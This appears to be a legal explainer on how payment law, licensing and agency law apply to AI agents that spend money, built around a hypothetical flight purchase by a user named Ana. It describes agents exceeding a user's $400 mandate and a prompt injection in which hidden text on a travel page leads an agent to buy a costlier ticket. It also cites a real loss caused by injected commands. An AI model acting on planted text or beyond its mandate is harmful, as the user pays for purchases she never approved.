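# Which financial laws govern AI agents that hold funds and transact

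## How an AI agent comes to hold and move money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out a task in several steps without a person approving each one. Since 2025, those steps have increasingly included spending money. Agents book travel, reorder stock, pay for data and rent computing power, and some trade crypto-assets. An agent's user is the person or company it acts for, and the agent provider is the company that offers it. The agent's mandate is what the user has allowed it to do, in terms of amounts, sellers, purposes and time.

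Legislators wrote financial statutes for human customers, banks, brokers and licensed payments companies, not for AI agents. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, a briefing from the US law firm Fenwick by Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues, finds no clear answer in federal or state law on who should pay when an agent gets a payment wrong. It could be the user, the developer, the merchant, or the bank or other company that offered the agent.

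Part of the difficulty is that agents access money through four arrangements, which differ in who holds the money and who can stop a payment.

### The user's own login or card

In the simplest arrangement, the user gives the agent a saved card number, or the password to a shopping or bank account, and the agent fills in the checkout page as the user would. The bank does not have to do anything new. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a holiday in Argentina below a set price, paid for with the user's card that earns the most rewards. The agent searches several sites, watches prices, picks the card and completes the purchase.

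Suppose the agent books a $90 hotel room by entering the user's card number on the hotel's site. The hotel's bank sends a request through the card network to the user's bank, which checks the balance or credit line, screens for fraud and approves the payment. The money usually moves a day or more later. With a debit card, it stays in the user's bank until then; with a credit card, the bank lends it. The agent provider never holds the money. The user's bank can decline the request, the user can cancel the card, and the hotel can refuse or refund the booking. The agent provider can stop the purchase by halting its software, but only before checkout.

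A bank can't tell from a card number that software entered it. The agent's speed may reveal it, since many fraud systems flag a rapid series of payment requests, which an agent can legitimately produce in seconds, as Freshfields points out. Open banking gives an agent similar access without the customer's password, because banks let outside companies start payments from a customer's account with the customer's consent.

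### A limited token or virtual card

Card networks and wallet companies now let agents pay with a token, a number that stands in for the real card number. The user links a card once and proves who they are. The network or bank then issues a token for that agent's use, and the user can limit how much the agent may spend and where. To pay for the hotel room, the agent presents the token, the network matches it to the real card, and the user's bank approves the $90 if it falls within the limits.

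The money stays with the user's bank, but the token adds more ways to stop a payment. The user can cancel the token and keep the card, and a payment over the cap fails automatically. A thief who steals the token can make only the payments it allows.

The large payment companies are building this arrangement. PayPal's terms for a new agentic payment type took effect on 23 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *PayPal Sets Virtual Card Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026). PayPal has also agreed to pilot Mastercard's Agent Pay, which combines card tokens with passkeys, logins tied to the user's device (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and PayPal Make Trust the Core of Agentic Commerce*). Mastercard has since formed partnerships with OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

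The limit can also be set outside the card number. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, lets a user set a target price, and the agent orders when the price drops below it. Alipay also plans a "wallet agent" that would compare the user's original request and budget with what the shopping agent did, and pay only if they match. A separate identity service already checks its agent payments and either pays, asks the user, or refuses and keeps a record. The technology reporter 李 (2026) describes both the wallet agent and the identity service in *支付宝推出三大“AI收”能力，机器狗也能自己买单*. Such checks may or may not prove anything in a dispute.

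### A balance that a company holds

Here the user pays in advance. The agent provider, or a partner company, takes $200 from the user's bank account and records a $200 balance. To book the $90 room, the agent sends a request to that company, which checks the remaining budget and pays the hotel out of its own account. The user now holds a claim on the company instead of a bank deposit.

The company, too, now holds the power to stop the payment, by freezing the balance or refusing the request. The user's bank can't stop the hotel payment because it saw only the $200 transfer. Freshfields describes "AI wallets" of this kind, in which the agent can spend up to a cap without approval for each purchase.

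The balance may also be in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company that keeps the digital keys to a customer's tokens runs a hosted wallet. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that such companies ordinarily top up all their customers' agents from a single treasury. Anyone reading the public record then sees one source of funds for thousands of spenders and cannot tell whose money is whose.

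Ramp, which manages company spending, seems to belong in this category. Solana Compass, a small trade site, reports that in August 2026 Ramp opened agent wallets to more than 70,000 business customers, whose agents can spend stablecoins against company budgets without approval for each payment. The classification depends on who holds the keys, and in some products the provider and the customer each hold part of a key.

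### A self-custody wallet

With a self-custody wallet, only the owner or the owner's software holds the keys. The owner sends stablecoins to the wallet's address and lets the agent sign with the key. The agent can then move the money without going through a bank or payment company.

Agents more often buy a piece of data that costs a few cents than a hotel room. The agent asks a server for the data and receives a price. It signs an authorisation for that amount and sends the request again. A go-between called a facilitator checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The tokens move to the seller and the server delivers the data. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, stresses that no human reviews anything between signature and settlement, so there is no point at which to add a confirmation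 step or a hold.

Before the agent signs a transaction, the owner can empty the wallet or, with some designs, write a spending limit into its code. Very little can be done afterwards. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that a blockchain has no central operator who could halt or reverse a transfer. They note, however, that companies that hold keys for customers can block a payment, exchanges can identify people who convert tokens to ordinary money, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens at a given address. A freeze may keep a thief from spending the tokens, but it does not return them to the owner.

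Agents started using blockchains early because nobody has to open an account. At a bank, an agent's operator must complete identity checks, obtain permissions and agree to contracts about liability, while a blockchain accepts any valid signature. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, expects experiments to concentrate on blockchains for this reason, but says this does not make crypto safer or preferable.

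### How much agents spend

Most figures on agents' payments come from blockchains, because anyone can read them. Card purchases leave no public ledger. In research it commissioned with the data firm Artemis, Visa expects people to use cards for consumer-sized purchases and machines to use stablecoins for tiny payments to each other. The data is therefore best for the payments that involve individual consumers least. Alipay reports that the purchase tasks its users gave to agents grew sevenfold in five months, but this figure doesn't show how many tasks there were.

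Nearly all the public data concern x402, a protocol that attaches a stablecoin payment to a web request. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis showing about 1,500 x402 payments on the blockchain Base by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. Over 87% were for less than ten cents. Three attempts to examine what such counts include produced much smaller figures.

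| Count | Coverage | Raw total | After screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million payments, $44.1 million | Independent demand between $187,861 and $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million payments, $52.7 million | $25.6 million looks like commerce, and 0.6% to 7.5% of that looks like agents |
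| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 2026 | Not comparable | $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments, without identified wash and test activity |

Ling and colleagues sorted every payment by where the money ended up. In 21% of payments, a wallet paid itself or the money circled within a closed group of wallets. Another 64% went between wallets that appeared linked, for example because the same source had funded them. That 64% may include honest companies moving money among their own customers' agents, so not all of it can be counted as fake. But inflating the payment count costs little, because the facilitators pay the network fees, which the researchers estimate came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments. There were also few sellers. About 25,000 services advertised on Base led back to 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10.

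Hodge tried to distinguish payments made by AI agents from those made by ordinary scripts, and estimated that agents accounted for roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. His test assumes that an agent buys from several sellers and pays varying prices. He concedes that it would miss an agent that buys one thing from one seller all day, so his figure may well be too low.

Sources disagree even on whether agent payments are growing or shrinking. Adams (2026), in *Is there an agentic payments bubble?*, reports that x402 volume fell 93% in 2026. Yet Solana Compass cites the protocol's own dashboard for $24.2 million in the 30 days to 24 August, nearly half of what Hodge found in some sixteen months. These figures cannot all measure the same thing. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, which Chainalysis sees as a sign of real use. That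 is weak evidence, since a fleet of scripted wallets would also spend as soon as its operator funded it. The safest reading is that agents make payments without supervision every day, but in sums that are still trivial beside those of any card network.

### What financial statutes attach to

Payment rules can apply to an activity, a person, an account or an instrument. Often they apply to an activity. US states require a licence from a business that receives money in order to pass it on, whatever the business calls itself, and the business must also register with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Other rules apply to a particular kind of person, such as the duties of a bank or protections reserved for consumers. Others apply to an account. Regulation E, the main US rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, is generally understood to cover deposit accounts at financial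 institutions, and Klungness and colleagues note that its protections do not extend to payments made purely in crypto. Still other rules apply to an instrument, such as a card, a share or a stablecoin.

The same $90 can therefore fall under different statutes depending on which of the four arrangements was used to move it. The agent itself fits poorly into any of these categories. Gong writes that the party with legal standing is still a human or an institution, while a model developer, a wallet operator, a data supplier and further agents, each run by somebody else, may be behind the agent. Regulators have to decide which of those companies, if any, carries on the regulated activity.

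The regulatory perimeter separates activities that need a financial licence from those that do not. A company is usually inside it if it takes in customers' money and outside it if it only supplies software. Many agent providers are somewhere between these two cases, and whether they need a licence depends on the legal test for holding money.

People often confuse licensing with loss allocation. Licensing comes before any payment and determines whether a firm may do this business and on what conditions. The firm must hold capital, check its customers' identities and keep their money separate from its own. A regulator can fine or shut down a firm that breaks these conditions. Loss allocation comes after a payment has gone wrong and determines who bears the loss. In payment law, that usually depends on whether the payment was authorised, meaning that the law treats it as the account holder's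 own and the bank need not refund it.

Whether a firm needs a licence doesn't determine whether it must compensate a customer. A fully licensed bank may owe its customer nothing for a bad purchase, while a software company that needs no licence may owe damages under its contract. British rules make payment firms reimburse most consumers whom a fraudster has tricked into sending money, even if the firm did nothing wrong.

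### Ana's flight

A hypothetical purchase raises these questions together. Ana, a consumer, has saved her debit card with an agent provider. She tells her agent to buy a refundable flight for up to $400. An hour later, $1,150 has left her bank account for a non-refundable ticket. She had set no cap on the card, so the $400 limit existed only in her instruction. The airline never saw that instruction and declines to cancel the ticket. This could have happened in three ways.

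(a) The agent misreads her instructions without anyone interfering. It takes $400 as a target and "refundable" as a preference, finds nothing that matches both, and buys the fare that best suits her dates. Real agents have made larger mistakes. Marino and Juels mention one that tried to tip someone $100 in crypto and sent tokens worth $450,000.

(b) Text planted on a web page misleads the agent. While comparing fares, the agent opens a travel page where a stranger has planted a line, hidden from human readers, stating that the traveller has approved a more expensive ticket. The agent acts on it. Ana did not write the line, and neither did the agent provider or the airline. Marino and Juels describe a similar loss, in which an attacker's injected commands made an agent send about $100,000 in crypto.

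(c) A thief copies the login the agent uses to access Ana's card and buys the $1,150 ticket directly. The agent, still looking for a $400 fare, plays no part in the purchase.

With a token, a held balance or a self-custody wallet, the $1,150 would start in a different place and different people could have stopped the payment. The three versions would otherwise run the same way, with Ana's bank receiving the same card details for the same amount from the same airline.

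## Five views on which law should govern

Ana's contract with the agent provider, the card network's rules and consumer statutes already apply to her $1,150 ticket. Regulators, think tanks, payment companies and lawyers disagree about whether those rules are good enough and, if they aren't, who should write better ones. Their positions fall into five overlapping groups. Officials at one regulator, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), have made statements that support several of them.

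### Existing law already reaches the firm behind the agent

People who hold this view argue that a company that makes payments for customers provides a payment service, whether a clerk, a fixed program or an AI model decides when to pay. Replacing the clerk with a model changes the firm's risks but not its legal position, so regulators need only identify the company behind the agent and apply the rules for its activities.

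British regulators have worked out in the most detail how existing law applies to AI agents. Four of them cooperate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers. On 16 November they sent ministers a joint letter setting out what they expect of companies bringing such agents to market (DRCF, 2026). They complained in it that, with some of these companies, "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

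Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK eight days later. The CMA (2026) responded the same day, saying that agents are subject to the same consumer protection rules as any other product. Companies must communicate clearly with customers, include key information, and use fair terms.

Also on 24 November, the FCA set out its own position in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, rather than only giving information. The company behind such an agent must work out which of these activities need authorisation, the British term for a financial licence. Activities that may need it include payment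 services, certain information services, financial promotions, credit broking (bringing borrowers and lenders together) and financial advice.

The FCA's bluntest warning was to technology companies. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, reports that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation, because Parliament sets the boundary of regulation. The FCA says it has powers to step in where a company offers regulated services without permission, and will use them if necessary.

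A product can also cross the boundary after its launch. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an app that starts by only presenting financial information and later adds functions that need a licence. The FCA admits that the boundary is harder to judge when a language model uses personal context. A general explanation of savings accounts is usually unregulated, but a recommendation fitted to one person's income and debts may be regulated advice, and a chatbot can move from one to the other within a conversation.

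Banks and other licensed firms, along with their senior managers, stay responsible for an AI system even when they buy it from another company. They must show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates and which controls would work both in real time and under stress. The Consumer Duty, the FCA's general standard for how firms treat retail customers, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

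Licensed firms will also deal with agents that act for their customers. The FCA wants each firm to work out how it would know that it is dealing with an agent, which consents are in place, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. It also asks firms to consider whether they should accept a payment ordered by an AI agent or made from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. Firms have to set their own policies on these points, and the FCA's questions don't settle whether a bank owes Ana $1,150.

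The FCA's separate guidance for consumers describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent operate within set limits. It also encourages people to find out what protection they have if a transaction goes wrong. By 30 November the FCA was describing "good and poor practice" for firms and calling for clear limits on agents, according to *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026). The FCA also plans an Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together technology companies, financial firms and policymakers to examine how agents can fit into the UK market. It had not set a date when it announced the sprint.

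How far existing law applies depends on how the agent accesses the money. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a system that only stores card details or passes them to a merchant may need no authorisation under British payment rules. A system that can initiate payments for the payer, or that holds funds in its own wallet, may be providing a regulated service. For example, a provider whose agent enters a customer's saved card number at checkout might not need a licence, while one that holds a balance for the customer might. Even when the service is regulated, someone has to decide whether the platform provider, the operator or another institution needs the licence.

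Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US federal consumer protection agency, gave the clearest American statement of this view at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) summarizes his position as holding that a company stays responsible for what its agents do. When a person tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He thinks companies describe agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability.

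Ferguson would wait to see whether product liability and consumer protection law prove insufficient before supporting new statutes. He warned against listening only to established companies about how to regulate them. He also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes this as an informal federal standard under which companies will need tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced.

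The tool comparison works well against a company that sends out an agent and then disowns the result. It helps Ana less, because she also told a tool to do something. In version (a) the tool did something else, and the comparison doesn't settle whether Ana or the company that built the tool should pay for the difference. The FTC's powers are also narrower than Ferguson's language suggests. It can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, but Congress left banks outside its jurisdiction, so it cannot order Ana's bank to refund her. Ferguson himself told a Senate committee in April that the FTC should not become "the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Hughes, 2026, *US FTC shouldn't be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says*).

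Some statutes also require a particular state of mind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, agrees that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but he told a Senate hearing that hacking law is poorly suited to agents. The federal computer crime statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a system, and a company whose agent broke in on its own may not have intended that. The same problem arises in financial law wherever an offence depends on intent. Licensing rules mostly avoid it because they depend on what a business does.

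### Existing law applies but gives the wrong result

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank generally friendly to new technology, argued in early 2026 that a rule can apply to an agent's payment and still produce an outcome its drafters would not have wanted. *Agentic Commerce is Coming*, by Clemens, uses Regulation E as the main example. The regulation lets a consumer authorise a payment by a card, code or "other means", which presumably covers giving an agent a login. Clemens asks what happens if the agent orders the wrong item or quantity. He also imagines a shop that mistakenly lists a product at an absurdly high price, an error that a person would notice but an agent might miss and buy the product anyway.

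Clemens argues that in such cases the rule as written would leave consumers without the dispute rights they have for every other electronic payment, wherever the mistake occurred. He wants the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces Regulation E, to amend it and make clear that a consumer who authorises an agent does not give up all rights to have errors corrected. The bureau already has a related question open, having asked in August 2025 for comments on who may act as a consumer's "representative" under its rules on personal financial data.

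Clemens advocates agentic commerce and wants stronger rights because he thinks they would encourage adoption. He argues that people won't let software shop for them if they must bear the cost of every mistake it makes. He also expects companies that can't predict their liability to raise prices to cover the uncertainty and design costly workarounds, which are more likely to become the industry standard the longer regulators wait.

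The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives of public companies to certify personally that they have designed and evaluated effective internal controls. If an AI agent does the purchasing, the evidence of control is model parameters and automated logs instead of signed approvals. Clemens finds that the Act provides no way to judge whether such evidence is good enough, and that the securities regulator has given little guidance.

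This view is closer to the first than it looks. Clemens quotes Jodie Kelley, chief executive of the Electronic Transactions Association, a trade body for payment companies. She told a House committee in January 2026 that authorisation, consent, liability and auditability are principles that "apply in the agentic context". Clemens agrees, and expects courts to work out most of the details, but he objects to particular rules that assume a human initiated the transaction.

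British officials are also open to amending the law. The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*, as summarised by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the FCA is working with the Treasury to modernise payment regulation and will consider whether the rules need to change for agents. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, expects the biggest issues to include how users securely consent to a series of transactions, how disputes are settled and who is liable for errors. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* reported that the FCA was calling for tougher AI rules. The FCA told technology companies in November that the law already covers them, but it has doubts about whether that law is complete.

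An amendment could also put too much liability on banks. If Congress or the CFPB made banks refund every purchase outside an agent's mandate, Ana's bank would bear the loss when software it did not choose exceeded a $400 limit it never saw. The bank would also have little way to tell honest complaints from those of customers who regret a purchase and invent a limit afterwards. Any amendment that protects Ana therefore has to cover how the limit is proved as well as who is liable.

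### Card networks and protocols should settle matters first

Payment companies can answer the question of proof sooner than legislators can. A card network's rules are contracts that bind the banks on both sides of a payment, in many countries at once. These rules already determine which bank bears the loss when a cardholder disputes a charge, and the network can change them without new legislation. Technical protocols could also help by recording the user's mandate in a form that the shop and the bank can check.

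Even the head of a regulator supports the speed argument. "Legislation will never keep up," said Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, in the FCA's *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*. He still sees a role for regulators, and expects a growing part of the FCA's work to be "stewardship, as well as supervision", which suggests helping to shape what the industry builds instead of writing every rule in advance.

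The *AI Adoption Plan* from GoCardless, a company that collects payments directly from bank accounts, tells the industry to build identity, mandate, consent and revocability into its products from the start. GoCardless says these features separate an agent that acts on a person's behalf from one that acts instead of that person. It also wants to involve regulators early, arguing that standards will hold up less well if companies write them alone and present them afterwards. GoCardless would benefit from standards that suit its own products, but its position is more modest than a call for self-regulation.

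*The Industry Builds Its Own Regulator* (Vaughn, 2026) presents a stronger version of this view. It treats a new forum at the Secure Technology Alliance, an industry association, as the payment industry's own governing body while Congress stalls. That probably overstates the forum's role, since it can agree on standards but can't license anyone, and its existence doesn't oblige any company to join.

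The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, known as the Mills Review, found a more practical difficulty. The review, led by FCA executive director Sheldon Mills, reported in the summer of 2026. It notes that the market is already setting verification standards for particular uses, such as agentic commerce. According to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the findings, these standards may not work with one another, leading to poor outcomes for consumers. For example, one network might not recognise an agent that another network does.

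Private rules also bind only those who have agreed to them. Ana is not a party to the contract between her bank and the card network, and she has no vote on its terms. When an agent pays in stablecoins from a self-custody wallet, there may be no card network involved. And a protocol can only check limits that somebody has entered into it. Ana gave her $400 limit only in a message to her agent, so even a well-designed protocol would have let the $1,150 payment through.

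### Self-custody software is a tool, and its makers are not financial firms

Defenders of self-custody wallets, including the Washington advocacy group Coin Center, argue that a company that writes wallet software never receives customers' money and so can't transmit it. Financial licences exist because a firm that holds other people's money may lose it, steal it or go bankrupt. A software maker that holds no customer money doesn't create those risks, and most licence requirements, such as keeping customers' balances separate and paying back their funds, would have nothing to apply to.

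US regulators have accepted much of this. In May 2019 guidance, FinCEN reasoned that companies supplying software that others may use to transmit money are engaged in trade, not money transmission. A practical argument for this view is that anyone can copy and run published code, so a licence requirement would reach only the developers who put their names to their work.

In 2024, Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, dissented when the agency penalised Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because other people might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority and would chill innovation. The FTC vacated the order after he became chairman. His 2026 remarks are consistent with this dissent if the person who uses a tool is responsible for what it does and its maker ordinarily is not. Under that rule, the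 user of a self-custody agent would bear the loss.

The argument was easier to make for wallets that acted only when their owners pressed a button, but an AI agent decides when to sign, whom to pay and how much. If its provider runs the model on its own servers and can quickly change its instructions, the provider has considerable practical control over the money without holding a key. Products in which the provider and the customer each hold part of a key are even harder to classify. A test based only on who holds the keys would treat a programmer who published some code years ago the same as a company that steers thousands of wallets every day.

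Even if this view prevails, a user whose agent has emptied her wallet may have a claim for a defective product or a misleading promise. But she would be suing a company that has no duty to hold capital, or trying to find the person who received the tokens.

### Agents need legal machinery of their own

The most ambitious proposals respond to a gap in the records. A bank that receives a payment request from an agent may be able to verify the agent's credentials, but it usually can't check who is responsible for the agent, what that person authorized, or whether the authorization is still in force.

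The Mills Review calls for a modest set of new tools. One is a digital identity for the human user, so that a firm can verify who is granting authority. Another is a separate Agent ID, so that the firm can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. The review also recommends that consumers be able to limit and withdraw the authority they give an agent, and that others be able to verify it. UK law does not currently define agent identity, and the review does not propose a particular scheme. The industry calls checks on an agent's identity and authority "know your agent", after the "know your customer" checks that banks make when someone opens an account.

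Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go much further with what they call the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. They distinguish technical authorisation from legal authority. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. Blycha and colleagues call this the "legal attribution gap". Courts can close it case by case, but slowly, after the harm and without any connection to the systems that caused it.

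The proposal has three main parts. An independent registry would list each AI agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified legal person, a human being or a company. Each registered agent would be cryptographically bound to a "smart legal instrument", a contract or set of permissions that a computer can evaluate. Each time the agent tries to act, the system would check the act against that instrument and against the legislation and court decisions then in force. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority, a power the paper calls a legal kill switch. Organisations would admit only registered agents, and governments could make registration a condition of taking part in the economy.

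None of this would make the agent a legal person. Tying every agent to a person helps make the first view workable, since a regulator can't apply existing law to the firm behind an agent without knowing which firm that is. Blycha and colleagues also connect the registry to the debate over strict liability, which would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault. They argue that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents at all unless they had a way to manage and insure the liability.

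If Ana's instrument contained the words "refundable" and "no more than $400", the system's check would refuse the $1,150 ticket in version (a), however the agent had read her instructions. It would also refuse the ticket in version (b), because the line planted on a travel page can mislead the agent, but the agent has no power to change the instrument. Version (c) is harder to stop because the thief uses the card login directly and bypasses the registered agent. The system would block that purchase only if the airline or the bank recognised it as an agent's payment and demanded a registration, and a thief can avoid that by posing as a human customer.

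The architecture is a design without a track record. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and its legislative basis, threat model and testing as open questions. Someone would also have to translate statutes and court decisions into a form that a computer can apply within moments. That may be manageable for a spending cap, but it is much harder for a standard such as the Consumer Duty, which requires a firm to judge what harm is foreseeable. Registers of users and spending limits would take far less work and would provide most of the benefit in a case like Ana's.

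### Where the views part

- **Responsibility:** whether a purchase that breaks the user's instructions is still the user's act, or belongs to the company that built or ran the agent.
- **Authorisation:** whether someone who gives an agent a card or login has authorised every payment it makes, or only those within the mandate.
- **Proof:** whether a record made under a card network's rules or a technical protocol should settle what the user allowed, or only count as evidence.
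- **Access:** whether a bank or shop may turn away an agent that its own customer has sent.
- **Custody:** whether a company that controls an agent's decisions but not the keys to its wallet holds or transmits the customer's money.
- **Advice and credit:** whether a company whose agent picks investments or loans is carrying on a licensed activity, or supplying software that the user directs.
- **Safety duties:** whether spending limits, logs and off switches should depend on a company's licence or on what its agent is able to do.
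- **Authorship:** whether legislators, regulators or payment companies should write the missing rules first.

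## Whose act is it when an agent makes a deal?

The airline can keep Ana's $1,150 only if somebody agreed to buy the ticket. A lawyer could describe the software that ordered it as Ana's tool, as her legal agent (a person or company with the legal power to bind another), or as a person in its own right. The choice affects who the buyer is and who owns any money the software controls.

| The software is | Who owes the airline | Who owns the money | What the $400 limit changes |
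|---|---|---|---|
| A tool | Ana, as if she had clicked "buy" | Ana, or a company that owes her a balance | Nothing, unless the airline knew of it |
| A legal agent | Ana, if the agent had authority or appeared to | Ana, and the agent must account for what it holds | It can free Ana from the purchase |
| A person | The software, if it bought in its own name | The software | It is a term between Ana and the software |

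Existing law mostly treats software as a tool, and Blycha and colleagues note that no legal system has yet made an AI system a legal person. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that a chatbot that had misinformed a passenger was effectively a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The Canadian tribunal called this argument "remarkable" and held the airline responsible. The case was about a seller's software giving wrong information, so it doesn't establish how far a buyer's software can commit the buyer.

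### Why agency law fits software badly

Agency law would give Ana her best argument against the airline, because a legal agent's power to bind someone has limits. Suppose she had hired Ben, a human travel agent. Her instruction to buy a refundable flight for up to $400 gives Ben express actual authority. He also has implied actual authority for whatever is customary or reasonably incidental to the job, such as giving the airline her date of birth. A non-refundable ticket for $1,150 falls outside both.

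Ana might still have to pay if Ben had apparent authority. This arises when her own words or conduct lead the airline to believe that Ben may act for her, and the airline reasonably relies on that belief. Ben can't create it by claiming to have permission. If Ana had once told the airline that Ben handled all her bookings, it could probably hold her to the ticket. Otherwise the airline would have to claim against Ben, who is generally liable for saying he had authority when he didn't. US credit card rules also use apparent authority to decide a separate question, whether the cardholder must pay a disputed charge.

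Much of this doesn't work if Ben is an AI agent. A legal agent consents to act for someone, owes that person loyalty and obedience, and can be sued for breaking those duties. An AI agent can't consent, owes no duties and has no assets to pay damages with. The American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, which US courts often follow, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as principals or agents. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whom Blycha and colleagues cite, finds that the main mechanisms for governing human agents have no simple equivalents for AI agents.

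Apparent authority is particularly hard to apply. An AI agent might show the airline a digital credential that Ana's provider issued. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether Ana has then told the airline that the agent may buy anything, including when the credential overstates what the user allowed.

Implied authority is no easier to apply. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching all the user's preferences, but with a one-hour connection in which the passenger must clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implicit condition. Goodwin expects courts to decide such disputes between users and providers case by case, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A court would have to rely largely on logs, because it can't question software as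 it could a person.

Courts could apply agency law by treating the company that provides the AI agent as the legal agent. Unlike software, a company can agree to act for Ana, owe her duties and pay damages. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a claim proceed on the theory that a company selling AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent. That was a discrimination case at an early stage, so it is only weak evidence of how a court might treat a shopping agent. Providers will probably also deny in their terms of service that they act as the user's agent.

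### Statutes that make the software a tool

Legislators dealt with part of this problem before AI agents existed. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999) is a model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review. An AI agent that buys a plane ticket fits this definition, though the word "agent" is misleading.

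Section 14 removes the need for a human to approve each contract. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), which enacts the model wording, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Colorado's version, *Automated transaction* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, also leaves the contract's terms to the ordinary law that applies to it.

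The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a matching provision, which matters most in New York. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. E-SIGN doesn't define when an agent's action is attributable to a person.

Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was "the act of the person", which under the official comments includes acts of the person's electronic agent. In one example from the comments, a company's computer orders goods when stock reaches a set level, and the order is the company's even though no employee saw it.

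In that example, one company both programs and uses the machine. The UETA comments explain that section 9 attributes a record to the person "operating or programing the machine", and never to the machine. With Ana's ticket, Ana uses the agent, but a different party, its provider, built it. The drafters' introduction says that such machines bind their user, which favors attributing the act to Ana. That is still weak support for holding her responsible for every mistake in software she did not write and can't inspect.

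In version (c), where a thief used Ana's card login, the order was not her act, and she could show this with evidence about security procedures. Version (b) is harder because her own tool placed the order after the planted text misled it. UETA leaves the effect of fraud to other law.

Section 14 makes a contract possible, but it doesn't prove that a particular user agreed to a shop's terms. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks "Pay"* asks whether an agent that clicks "I agree" binds a user who has never visited the shop's website. The law firm advises shops to make sure that a human accepts the terms, or that the user has expressly allowed the agent to do so.

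Lawyers often cite agency law and UETA together. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* lists both as possible grounds for attributing an agent's behaviour to the user. But the two can lead to opposite results when an agent exceeds its mandate. Under agency law, the user may not be bound by a deal the agent had no authority to make, while UETA treats the agent as the user's tool, so the user can be bound anyway.

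In a 1999 comment, the drafters wrote that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. They did not say how the interpretation should change, so a court could use the comment either to hold users to a wider range of surprising purchases or to give more weight to the limits users set.

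### Who can undo a mistake

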